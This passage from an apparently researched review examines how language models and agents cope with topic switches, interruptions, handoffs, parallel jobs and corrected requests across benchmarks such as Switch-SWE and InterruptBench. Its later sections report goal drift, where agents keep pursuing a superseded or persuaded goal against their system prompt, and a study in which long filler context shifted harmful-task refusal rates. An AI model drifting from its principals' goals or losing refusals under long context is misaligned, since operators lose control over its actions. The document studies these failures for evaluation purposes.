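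The labels improved when a phrase such as "switching gears" announced the pivot. F1 rose for every model on both kinds of conversation, and Llama improved most, from 0.55 to 0.77 on personas. The lists improved much less. On personas, o3's over-carry rate dropped from 31% to 18%, but Llama's fell only from 95% to 93%, and Gemma's rate on Wikipedia rose from 78% to 84%. Announcements also did little in Wang and Sun's tests of interference.

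Later pivots seemed harder to detect. As the pivot moved from the second user message towards the twentieth, F1 fell for most models, and it fell faster for those that don't reason. Over-carry went up and down without a clear trend. Part of the fall in F1 may be arithmetic, because conversations with later pivots contain more ordinary messages that the model can mislabel. Suppose a model catches 90% of pivots and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. With four other messages per pivot, its F1 is 0.86. With twenty, its F1 is 0.62, although its error rates are the same. Sinha and colleagues also report that GPT-4o missed more of the late pivots, which this arithmetic cannot explain.

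The study collected the models' answers but did not score them. The model lists which messages are relevant, but the whole conversation stays in its context regardless. It might list a stale message and still answer correctly, or return an empty list and still be influenced by the old topic. The over-carry rate matters most for a harness that uses such a list to decide what to put in the model's context next.

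### One task spread over several messages

The task never changes in a third experiment, though people often cite it as evidence about switching. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user, played by a second language model, first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per message.

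The researchers ran 600 instructions on 15 models, ten times each, under three conditions. The model received the instruction in full, split into a bulleted list in one message, or split into pieces sent one at a time. The tasks were to write code, database queries and commands for other software, do sums, caption tables, and summarize documents.

The often-quoted loss of 39% is the average relative fall from the full instruction to the piecemeal conversation. Each task has equal weight, so Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 11.6 to 1.6 points on summaries counts as a loss of 86%. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so breaking up and rewording the instruction explains little of the fall. The paper's opening figure gives a loss of 35% without naming a baseline. This may be the fall from the bulleted list to the piecemeal conversation, which is about 36% based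 on the averages in the main table.

Laban and Hayashi split the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction over repeated runs, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentiles:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% when models received the request piecemeal rather than in full. These two measures are coarse on the four tasks with only right and wrong answers. If a model solves an instruction in two to eight of its ten runs, the usual percentile formula gives both an aptitude and an unreliability of 100. A model whose chance of success dropped from near certainty to one in two would therefore show almost no loss of aptitude. The results show that a piecemeal request more often makes success uncertain than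 impossible.

Even with randomness in word choice at its lowest setting for both the simulated user and GPT-4o, unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 3 when GPT-4o had the full instruction. One different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

Laban and Hayashi attribute the losses mainly to models answering too early. A model guesses the missing facts, gives a complete solution, and then builds on that solution when the real facts arrive. Two further tests fit this account. In the first, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and their scores did not fall, so a conversation of several turns is not harmful in itself. The models could keep their earlier translation as new sentences arrived, but a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

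The second test comes close to isolating the effect of the history. At the end of the piecemeal conversation, the user repeated all the facts in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% over four tasks, compared with 90.9% when it received the same facts in a fresh conversation. The earlier conversation thus lowered its score by about 14 points, and GPT-4o mini's by 18. Each conversation stayed on a single task, so the test doesn't show whether an hour spent on customer complaints would harm a later bug fix in the same way.

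According to The Decoder's February 2026 report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban and his team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and still found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. The improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the loss as a comparison with the single combined message, and the original loss on that baseline was about 36%. The biggest gains were in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

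Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found larger losses on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. They report that GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, although its four scores with full instructions average 91.1%, not 92.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The pieces of the instructions arrived in a logical order in this version, so a jumbled order can't explain the losses. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its accuracy on code, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in The Decoder's report unless the models or their settings differed greatly.

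Results are similar for medical questions. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented the possible answers to clinical questions over several turns instead of all at once. Across 17 models, this reduced accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions by up to 30% on average. Models that had first declined to answer later accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones.

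Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and more training cannot solve it, because a user's fragments leave their intention ambiguous and the model falls back on what an average user would want. Their formula is the same blend as in the theory of task inference, but over possible intentions instead of possible tasks. This argument is hard to reconcile with how well models do when given the bulleted list, since the user has supplied every fact in that list by the last message of a piecemeal conversation. The remaining ambiguity is about the model's own guesses, because a user who doesn't object to a wrong guess may seem to accept it.

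Liu and colleagues also tested a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation. It raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting is probably not the main problem. Having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request helped much more, raising GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%. They take this as proof that the assistant had been missing the user's intention. But the rewriting also keeps the earlier wrong answers out of the assistant's input, so the gain fits Laban and Hayashi's explanation equally well.

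Training seems to help more than should be possible under Liu and colleagues' theory. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait for the whole request before answering, using the answers each model gave to full instructions as examples. It calls the drop in performance from incomplete instructions "largely closeable", but notes that its test sets contain only about 100 instructions per task.

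## Experiments in which agents handle several tasks

The chat experiments measure how an old topic affects the next answer, but they cannot show whether an agent can leave a task half-finished and resume it later. Testing that requires tasks with many steps and files that change as the agent works. Switch-SWE, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, comes closest to the example of the developer who interrupts her assistant's work on the invoice bug with another task and then has it return to the bug.

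### Leaving a coding task and coming back

The benchmark has 200 main tasks from 19 Python projects, and each agent does every one of them twice. In the uninterrupted session, the agent receives the requests for the task one after another, followed by a request to submit the finished work. In the switched session, it receives the same messages in the same order, but requests for four other unfinished tasks come in between. For a main task A with three requests, the two sessions could look like this:

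$$S_{\text{base}} = (A_1, A_2, A_3, A_{\text{submit}})$$

$$S_{\text{switch}} = (A_1, \text{others}, A_2, \text{others}, A_3, A_{\text{submit}})$$

"Others" stands for one request from each of the interrupting tasks B, C, D and E. Removing everything except A from the second line leaves the first. Half of the switched sessions have at least 22 requests, and the typical session switches tasks 15 times and returns to A three times.

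The requests in Switch-SWE come from the history of real projects. The first is based on a bug report or a description of a proposed change, and the later ones mostly on comments that human reviewers made before accepting the change. Later requests add to earlier ones and never cancel them, so the agent has to satisfy all of them at the end. Switch-SWE therefore tests how agents return to a task, but not how they handle a user who changes their mind.

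Each of the five tasks has its own copy of the code, called a checkout, and every request names the folder to work in. The agent therefore doesn't have to notice a change of subject, which many models failed to do in the spliced chats. The uninterrupted session has the same five folders but uses only one. Nobody reminds the agent what it had decided about task A before it switched to other tasks.

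Only the work on A counts towards the score. A program applies the agent's submitted changes to a clean copy of the project and runs hidden tests, which are the same for both sessions. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, including both those that failed before the changes and those that already passed.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the resolution gap, which is the uninterrupted rate minus the switched rate. The last column, calculated from the reported token counts, shows how many times more text the agent processed in the whole switched session.

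| Agent | Uninterrupted | Switched | Gap | Gap, near | Gap, far | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 53.5 | 41.5 | 12.0 | 8 | 16 | 5.8× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 52.5 | 38.0 | 14.5 | 13 | 16 | 7.4× |
| GLM-5.3 (OpenCode) | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 11 | 3.1× |
| Kimi K3 (KimiCode) | 48.0 | 34.5 | 13.5 | 12 | 15 | 5.1× |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (OpenCode) | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 | 11 | 19 | 11.9× |
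| GPT-5.6 Terra (Codex) | 41.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 | 10 | 16 | 6.4× |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Gemini CLI) | 29.5 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 2 | 11 | 5.2× |

All seven agents solved fewer tasks in the switched sessions. The average share solved fell from 45.7% to 34.2%, a drop of about a quarter. GLM-5.3 overtook Claude Opus 5, which had solved the most tasks without interruptions, to take first place.

Each agent did each task only once per condition, and Chang and colleagues give no margins of error. If the two sessions are treated as independent samples, every gap in the table has a 95% margin of about nine or ten points either way, so GLM-5.3's and Gemini's gaps could be due to chance. The real margins are probably smaller, since both sessions use the same tasks, but calculating them requires the results for each task. The evidence for the average gap is stronger. Even if all seven agents succeeded and failed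 on exactly the same tasks, and so gave no more information than one agent, the margin would be just under ten points, which is smaller than the average gap. The evidence for the new ranking is much weaker, because GLM-5.3 beat Claude Opus 5 by only three tasks out of 200.

The token counts raise another doubt about GLM-5.3's lead. In the switched sessions, it spent about 84% of its tokens on A after returning to it, while the other six agents spent between 24% and 34%. Work on the interrupting tasks earns no credit, and an agent that skimps on them has a shorter, cleaner history when it returns to A. GLM-5.3 may therefore have led because it was hardly interrupted, rather than because it held its focus well. Its row in the paper's table may also contain a mistake. According to the text, switched sessions used 4.5 to 11.1 times as many tokens as uninterrupted ones, but the table's figures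 work out to 3.1 to 11.9 times, and GLM-5.3 has the lowest ratio.

The interrupting work itself used most of the extra tokens. The resumed work on A alone still took 1.4 to 3.0 times as many tokens as an entire uninterrupted session, although most agents made about as many model calls as before. The harness resends the history, so each call after an interruption includes text about the other tasks. If a developer switches back and forth in one session, the model processes the customer complaints again each time the assistant looks at the invoice bug.

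### Nearby and distant interruptions

For half of the main tasks, the four interruptions were near, meaning that they changed different files from the main task but in at least one of the same folders. For the other half, they were far, coming from folders that the main task never touched. The gap averaged 8.1 points for near interruptions and 14.9 for far ones, and it was larger for far interruptions in all seven agents.

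Near interruptions did less harm than far ones, which suggests that interference between similar items did not cause most of the losses. Tasks in the same part of the code share more names and rules that an agent could mix up, so interference should have made near interruptions more harmful. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work leaves the agent with knowledge of the code that it can reuse. The results fit this explanation, but they rightly don't claim it as the cause, because the two groups consist of different main tasks, 100 in each. If the far group happened to contain more tasks that depend on earlier decisions, all seven agents would show the same pattern, and their agreement would not be evidence about the effect of the interruptions.

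### Two failed sessions

Chang and colleagues read the logs of switched sessions and describe two recurring problems, which correspond to state loss and carry-over. They don't report how often each occurs, so the cases below only illustrate what can go wrong.

The example of state loss comes from Click, a library for writing command-line programs. Such programs have flags, which are options the user can switch on, and the programmer can give each flag a default. A default of "true" can mean either the literal value or that the flag counts as switched on and should pass along another value the programmer chose. The first request was to keep the literal value for yes/no flags and use the second meaning for all others. A later request extended this rule to defaults that a function computes when the program runs.

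In the uninterrupted session, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote one check that covered both kinds of default, and its code passed all 739 tests. In the switched session, after returning from the other tasks, it put the check only where the program handles computed defaults. As a result, an ordinary yes/no flag with the default "true" could come out as "false". The agent's own tests and all 732 hidden tests of existing behaviour passed, but four of the seven tests of the new behaviour failed.

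The agent had carried out the latest request and lost track of the first one. It is less certain whether the interruption caused this. According to Chang and colleagues, the agent had decided before it was interrupted that the code met the first request. If the session opened with that request, as in the schedule above, the agent had by then seen the same input as in the uninterrupted session, so it made the mistake by chance. The interruption may have made the agent less likely to notice the mistake later, but one pair of runs can't establish that.

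The carry-over example comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test software without paying for the real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had to repair the delivery of messages from a notification service to a queue. After working on four other tasks, it went back to the right folder and made the repair. When asked to submit, it listed the changes in all five folders, as if it had to submit all of them, and the run never produced a set of changes that the evaluator could apply. In the uninterrupted session, the agent passed all 13 tests.

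The log is good evidence of carry-over, since the other tasks' folders appear in the agent's commands. The practical harm is harder to judge, because a developer who looked in the right folder would have found the repair, even though the benchmark counts the task as unsolved. Chang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: faulty code, runs that stop before the end, and failures to submit. Failures to submit may matter less to a user than one would think from the score.

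Interruptions don't always lead to such failures. On a task from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built each new part on data it had set up before the interruptions and passed all 66 tests in both sessions.

### Is it the switching or the length?

Compared with an uninterrupted session, a switched session also has a history several times longer, more occasions for the harness to compact that history, and more chances to break off before the end. Any of these could lower the score even if the agent never confused two tasks. Switch-SWE has no control session to separate these effects from the effect of switching. Such a session would contain the same amount of other work but never make the agent leave A halfway. For instance, the agent could finish B to E before starting A.

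Other experiments measure how much a long history harms agents when nobody returns to unfinished work, and their results differ. In *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to fix about three related bugs in a row in the same code. Keeping the conversation from earlier bugs made little difference on average: agents fixed 36.9% of bugs with it and 36.5% when they started each bug with an empty conversation.

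The state of the code did hurt the agents' performance. When Jin and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier fixes with the correct ones, the agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs. In one chain, an agent had rewritten three unrelated files while fixing an early bug. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. Switch-SWE uses separate checkouts, which prevent this kind of damage. Developers who do all their work in one folder don't have that protection, so their losses could be larger than 11.5 points.

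In *Think or Remember* (2026), keeping the history did hurt agents' performance on new tasks. The agents worked through series of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments. They solved 17 of 96 new tasks when completed tasks stayed in the conversation, and 30 of 96 when each task started in a fresh one. State loss can't explain this drop of 13.5 percentage points, because there was no unfinished work to recover. The difference disappeared on repeated tasks, where the agents solved 9 of 32 with the history and 8 of 32 without it.

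Whether an old history does harm may therefore depend on whether it fits the new task. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this more directly by changing an agent's tools without warning. For example, an agent schedules a meeting and enters the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". On the next request, the agent sees the new name in the tool's definition but often writes "attendees" again, and the service saves a meeting without participants. When agents could find complete documentation with one search, those with an earlier task in the conversation always succeeded if the tool had stayed the same. With equally long histories but a changed tool, they succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time, depending on the kind of change and where it was documented, while agents with no earlier task succeeded 88% to 100% of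 the time. The failure became more common as the number of earlier tasks grew.

A long session can also go wrong when it has only one task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes an agent that had spent 8.2 hours reproducing an existing program called delta. In the next hour, it compared its version with the original 55 times, and 52 of those comparisons concerned syntax highlighting (the colouring of code on the screen). It passed no additional hidden tests in that hour. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code compared a much wider range of features and passed more hidden tests within half an hour. This was one run. On two other programs, the long session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was about half a point.

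*ReConMem* (2026), a study of memory systems for conversations about code, also reports that every system it tested did worse as conversations grew longer. The longer conversations may have contained harder questions, so this result adds little evidence that length itself hurts performance.

Context length alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap in Switch-SWE. Jin and colleagues found no loss from a longer conversation about related bugs, and near interruptions in Switch-SWE did less harm than far ones. But nobody has measured how much of the 11.5-point gap comes from switching itself. Chang and colleagues nearly closed the gap for two models with an add-on that hides the other tasks' history, but this also shortens the context, so their result doesn't separate the effect of switching from that of length.

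### Time limits and the choice of tasks

The time limit may also widen the gap. An agent has 900 seconds for each request. According to the main text of the Switch-SWE paper, it can continue after a timeout at most three times in the entire session, but the appendix seems to allow three retries for each request. If the main text is right, an agent in a switched session can use up its continuations on the interrupting tasks and have none left for task A. Calls with a longer history also tend to be slower, so an agent may get less done in 900 seconds after an interruption.

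Chang and colleagues selected the 200 main tasks partly by "earlier execution outcomes", but don't explain which outcomes. If they left out tasks that every agent or no agent could solve, that would be sensible, but it would make the gap larger than in everyday work, where many tasks are too easy or too hard for an interruption to change the result. If they chose tasks on which agents had already failed after a switch, that would be worse, because the selection itself would create part of the gap. They fixed the set before the reported runs, so they did not pick tasks to suit these results. Still, the 11.5-point gap applies only to this set and shouldn't be read as the average effect of interrupting a coding agent.

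### Taking over another agent's work

The effect of lost state is easier to isolate when a different agent finishes the task, because researchers can control what information it receives. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, stopped a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks, for example after its first edit or its first test result. A second agent then continued from the same files. It received either the original task alone or the task plus the first agent's full log, a summary, or notes in a fixed format.

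The additional information reduced the median number of steps by 20% to 59% and the number of tokens by 42% to 63%, because the second agent no longer had to find out what the first had changed and tested. The effect on success was smaller and less consistent. The full log raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 points, depending on the model. Summaries and notes raised it by 1 to 11 points, and the gains were statistically significant for only one of the three models.

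At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already solved the task, and the second only had to avoid breaking the solution. At the 110 points where the code was still incomplete, agents given only the files finished 14% to 24% of the tasks, and the best form of additional information raised this to 24% to 28%. All the models were open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, so the success rates may be low by current standards. The results suggest that an agent can often reconstruct lost state from the files, but that this takes extra time and tokens even when the task succeeds.

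### Several jobs on one machine

A user may also give an agent a new task before it has finished the last one and leave it to organise the work. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench to test this. A program releases tasks over time, such as compiling software or processing data. The agent can look up all the tasks released so far, choose which to claim, and pass them to subagents. It has one machine with four processor cores and eight gibibytes of memory. For comparison, each agent also does every task separately, on a machine used only for that task.

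Medium workloads have ten tasks that arrive over 20 minutes, and the agent has 150 minutes in total. Heavy workloads have 20 tasks that arrive over an hour, and the agent has 240 minutes in total. The scores below are percentages of the available credit, and the last column is the share of tasks in heavy workloads that the agent never claimed.

| Agent | Medium, alone | Medium, shared | Heavy, alone | Heavy, shared | Never claimed |
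|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5 | 79.7 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 35.4 | 48% |

On heavy workloads, every agent lost between 13.0 and 22.7 points. On medium workloads, the losses ranged from 1.8 to 25.1 points, though the two smallest (Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did almost equally well when given the medium tasks one at a time, but in the shared sessions GLM-5.3 delivered 54% and Kimi K3 delivered 68%.

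These losses resemble those in Switch-SWE but mostly have a different cause. Zhu and colleagues sorted the points lost on heavy workloads by what had happened to each task. Tasks that the agent never claimed, had not finished at the time limit, or completed only after using too much memory accounted for 7.3 of the 13.0 points that Claude Opus 5 lost. For the other four agents, such tasks accounted for 16.4 to 25.6 points. In three cases this is more than the agent's total loss, because the agent gained points elsewhere. Tasks that an agent completed normally accounted for a net loss of at most 1.3 points. If agents had often confused one task with another, many of the tasks they completed should have failed the tests.

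Much of the shortfall arose because some agents worked on too few tasks at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed about 600 minutes to do a heavy workload's tasks one at a time, but it had only 240. To finish, it would have had to work on several at once, but it never held more than three and often held only one. GLM-5.3 did the same in six of its 15 heavy sessions. Claude Opus 5 always claimed all 20 tasks and had between 6 and 19 open at its busiest. GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions, by contrast, ended after an average of 174 of the 240 minutes, with almost a third of the tasks unclaimed.

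An agent may work on one task at a time in one session and several at once in the next. In one test, Kimi K3 was given 30 tasks in three runs with the same setup. It completed all 30 in the first and third runs but only 6 in the second, when it worked on one task at a time, so the average of 22 doesn't represent any of the runs.

Zhu and colleagues tried a simple remedy in which a program, rather than GLM-5.3, decided how many tasks to run at once and always kept two going. This scored 2.7 points higher than the agent's own management on medium workloads and 1.6 points lower on heavy ones. Doing one task at a time scored much lower, at 39.5% on medium workloads and 28.6% on heavy ones. Written advice on managing the work raised the medium score from 53.9% to 60.2%, but on heavy workloads GLM-5.3 claimed more tasks and delivered less, and its score fell from 44.4% to 39.2%. The researchers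 tested these variants only on GLM-5.3, so keeping two tasks running may not suit other models.

The two settings differed in more than the number of tasks, which complicates the comparison. In the shared sessions, a prompt told the agent to complete as many tasks as it could as fast as it could, while in the single runs the agent received only the task. The machine also didn't enforce the memory limit. Instead, the researchers gave no credit for tasks completed after an agent exceeded it, which affected six of Kimi K3's 15 heavy sessions. The size of each loss is also uncertain because there were only five heavy workloads.

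Tasks sometimes interfered with each other through shared files. Three of the tasks had the agent write its answer to the same file, and half of the medium workloads contained two of these. The file could hold only one answer when the tests ran at the end, so the two tasks never both passed. This flaw lowered every agent's score on medium workloads by at least 3.9 points, more than Claude Opus 5's net loss of 1.8. Shared files also helped when one task's output happened to satisfy another task's test.

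Users might accept the lower scores, because all the agents earned more credit per minute in the shared sessions than when they did the tasks one by one. On medium workloads, they earned 1.5 to 2.2 times as much per minute. On heavy workloads, GPT-5.6 Sol earned only 4% more per minute, while GLM-5.3 earned about two and a half times as much.

### Users who change a request midway

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user takes back part of a request, which never happens in Switch-SWE or AOS-Bench. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, adapts 165 web tasks on copies of a forum, a code host, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a map service. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed first request and a later message that corrects it by adding a missing detail, changing a wrong one, or withdrawing a condition the user no longer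 wants. The message arrives when the agent has taken 60% of the steps it needed in an earlier run of the flawed request.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed after receiving the message, with the share it completed without ever receiving it in brackets. All figures are calculated from the reported numbers of tasks.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
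| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The models clearly used the messages. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption, and more time after that helped little. The bracketed runs were bound to do badly because they had to work from an incomplete or wrong request. To measure how much the interruptions hurt performance, Zou and colleagues would need runs in which the agent has the complete, correct request from the start, and they don't include any. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 45% to 48% could therefore come from the interruptions or from the difficulty of the websites.

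Retractions are also a weaker test than revisions. Zou and colleagues required every message to be necessary for the right answer, but Claude Opus 4.5 completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without the retraction, so the withdrawn condition evidently often made no difference to the answer. By contrast, hardly any revision tasks succeeded without the correction.

One of the map tasks shows how an agent can keep acting on an outdated assumption. The user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent looks up the route from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, an art museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported travel times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site recalculate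 the route before answering.

The old value was in both the conversation and the web page here. An agent can fully understand the correction and still fail if it doesn't redo the work that depended on the old value. Similarly, after the developer changes her mind about the dates on old invoices, her assistant may accept the new rule but leave code in the project that it wrote under the old one. Deleting the outdated instruction from the history would not fix that code.

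Zou and colleagues also tested requests that needed up to three corrections. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 21% of these tasks after one correction, 36% after two and 42% after all three. Success rises because each correction supplies something that was missing, so we can't tell from these figures whether repeated interruptions confuse the agent. Zou and colleagues see signs of confusion in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose success rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third correction, but that is a difference of one task.

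They also conclude that large models cope better with late interruptions and smaller ones with early interruptions. The table behind this claim can't be right as printed. At three of the four interruption times, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical results on all five websites, and Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3 do at the latest time. Until someone corrects the table, the best time to interrupt an agent is still unknown.

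## Experiments on whether goals and rules survive a switch

Switch-SWE and AOS-Bench score finished work, not whether the agent followed its rules along the way. Other experiments test whether agents keep to a goal or rule after a long stretch of other work. When an agent breaks a rule, the developer needs to know whether the rule was still in its context or had been removed by compaction, because putting the rule back helps most when it was missing.

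### Returning to an original goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long run. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulation in which an agent manages investments for a fictional firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, gives the agent the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives new share prices and uses tools to trade.

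In the version closest to a context switch, the same prompt tells the agent to start by maximising profit, as a means to its real goal, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund has reached a certain size. The agent has to look up the fund's size and notice for itself that the profit phase is over. The simulation ends this phase after a fixed number of steps, up to 64, whatever the agent buys. By then, over 95% of the portfolio is in profitable companies with high emissions, so the agent has to change what it buys and also sell what it holds. Arike and colleagues score the ten steps that follow:

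$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into low-emission stocks, and $\psi$ is the share of its portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end. The subscript $e$ marks the run with a profit phase, and $b$ marks a baseline run without one. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% after the profit phase, its drift through actions is 0.2. Negative differences count as zero, so random variation alone raises the average. An agent that is equally likely to land ten percentage points above or below its baseline would average 0.05 without drifting, so a score that small is little evidence of drift.

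All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and it kept slightly too many old ones only under the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models generally drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept more of the old ones as the profit phase grew longer. Its mistake resembles that of the InterruptBench agent that acknowledged a new starting point but left the old one in the form.

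Persuasion caused less drift than a phase of pursuing profit. In another version of the experiment, the agent had one goal throughout but received emails and news articles that argued for the opposite goal. Agents barely drifted when the system prompt stated their goal emphatically ("your one and only goal"). With an equally emphatic prompt, three of the four models still drifted substantially in the runs with a profit phase.

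Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. The first was the distance between the instructions and the decision, in which case any filler of the same length should produce the same drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, drift fell sharply in almost every case. The second was that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the agent's replies in the profit phase with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too.

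This is weaker evidence for pattern-matching than it seems, because an agent that copies the nonsense makes no tool calls and so gets the maximum score without having gone back to pursuing profit. The test shows that agents can start repeating the form of earlier replies, but not that they adopt an earlier goal. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive" but conclude that pattern-matching is the primary mechanism, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Task inference would also explain the results, since a long record of seeking profit is evidence that profit is the task.

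To test the last explanation, that some models remind themselves of the real goal better than others, they swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued one by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were again not significant, but they suggest that an agent can pick up drift from another model's history.

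### Continuing another agent's history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) followed up this result with models from 2025. They used the same simulation but usually made profit the real goal and emissions the distraction. During 30 steps of persuasion, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly drifted, but the older GPT-4o mini did.

The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally began drifting further as soon as they took over. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. Every model continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the ranking might change with a different history.

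Recovery was harder when the inherited history included a period spent on another goal. GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps cutting emissions, then ten more in which it should have returned to seeking profit, before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks, so the drift again came from inaction.

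Some of this drift may come from confusion about the instructions. Menon and colleagues compared two prompts in the persuasion experiment, only one of which explicitly said that the agent must reinvest the value of stocks it already held. GPT-5 mini drifted with the vaguer prompt but consistently kept to its goal with the explicit one. The wording made little difference for the other models.

Giving the second agent a full log helped it in KC and Budathoki's experiment, but a full log can also pass on the first agent's departures from its instructions. This could happen without anyone planning a handover if a harness switches models in the middle of a long session.

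An agent can also keep pursuing an outdated goal because of its own history. Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then silently edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. GPT, Gemini and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers could not tell whether these models failed to detect the change or detected it and continued anyway. The only sign of the change was the mismatch between the new instructions and the agent's earlier actions. Codex adds a new message when permissions change, but this experiment doesn't show whether such a message would have helped.

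A single test with conflicting instructions is a poor guide to how a model will behave after a long history. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, which were among the models that drifted least, followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it next most often, yet drifted in several other experiments. Gemini and the standard Claude mostly followed the user.

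Menon and colleagues also built an emergency room simulation and report that the effect of an inherited history depended strongly on the environment. In this simulation, the agent's goal is to put insured patients first, but it faces pressure to put the most seriously ill first. An agent that drifts moves towards normal medical practice, so a low drift score isn't clearly a good result.

### Refusals in long contexts

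Models also refuse harmful requests because of their training, which summarizing the context cannot remove, but a long context can still change how often they refuse. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler added. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results section reports a fall to half the original level.

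These changes don't show that one model became safer and the other more dangerous, because both were losing the ability to do the tasks at all. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. GPT-5 refused most harmful requests at every length they tested. In the two models compared, filler was less damaging before the task, where old work would normally be, than after it.

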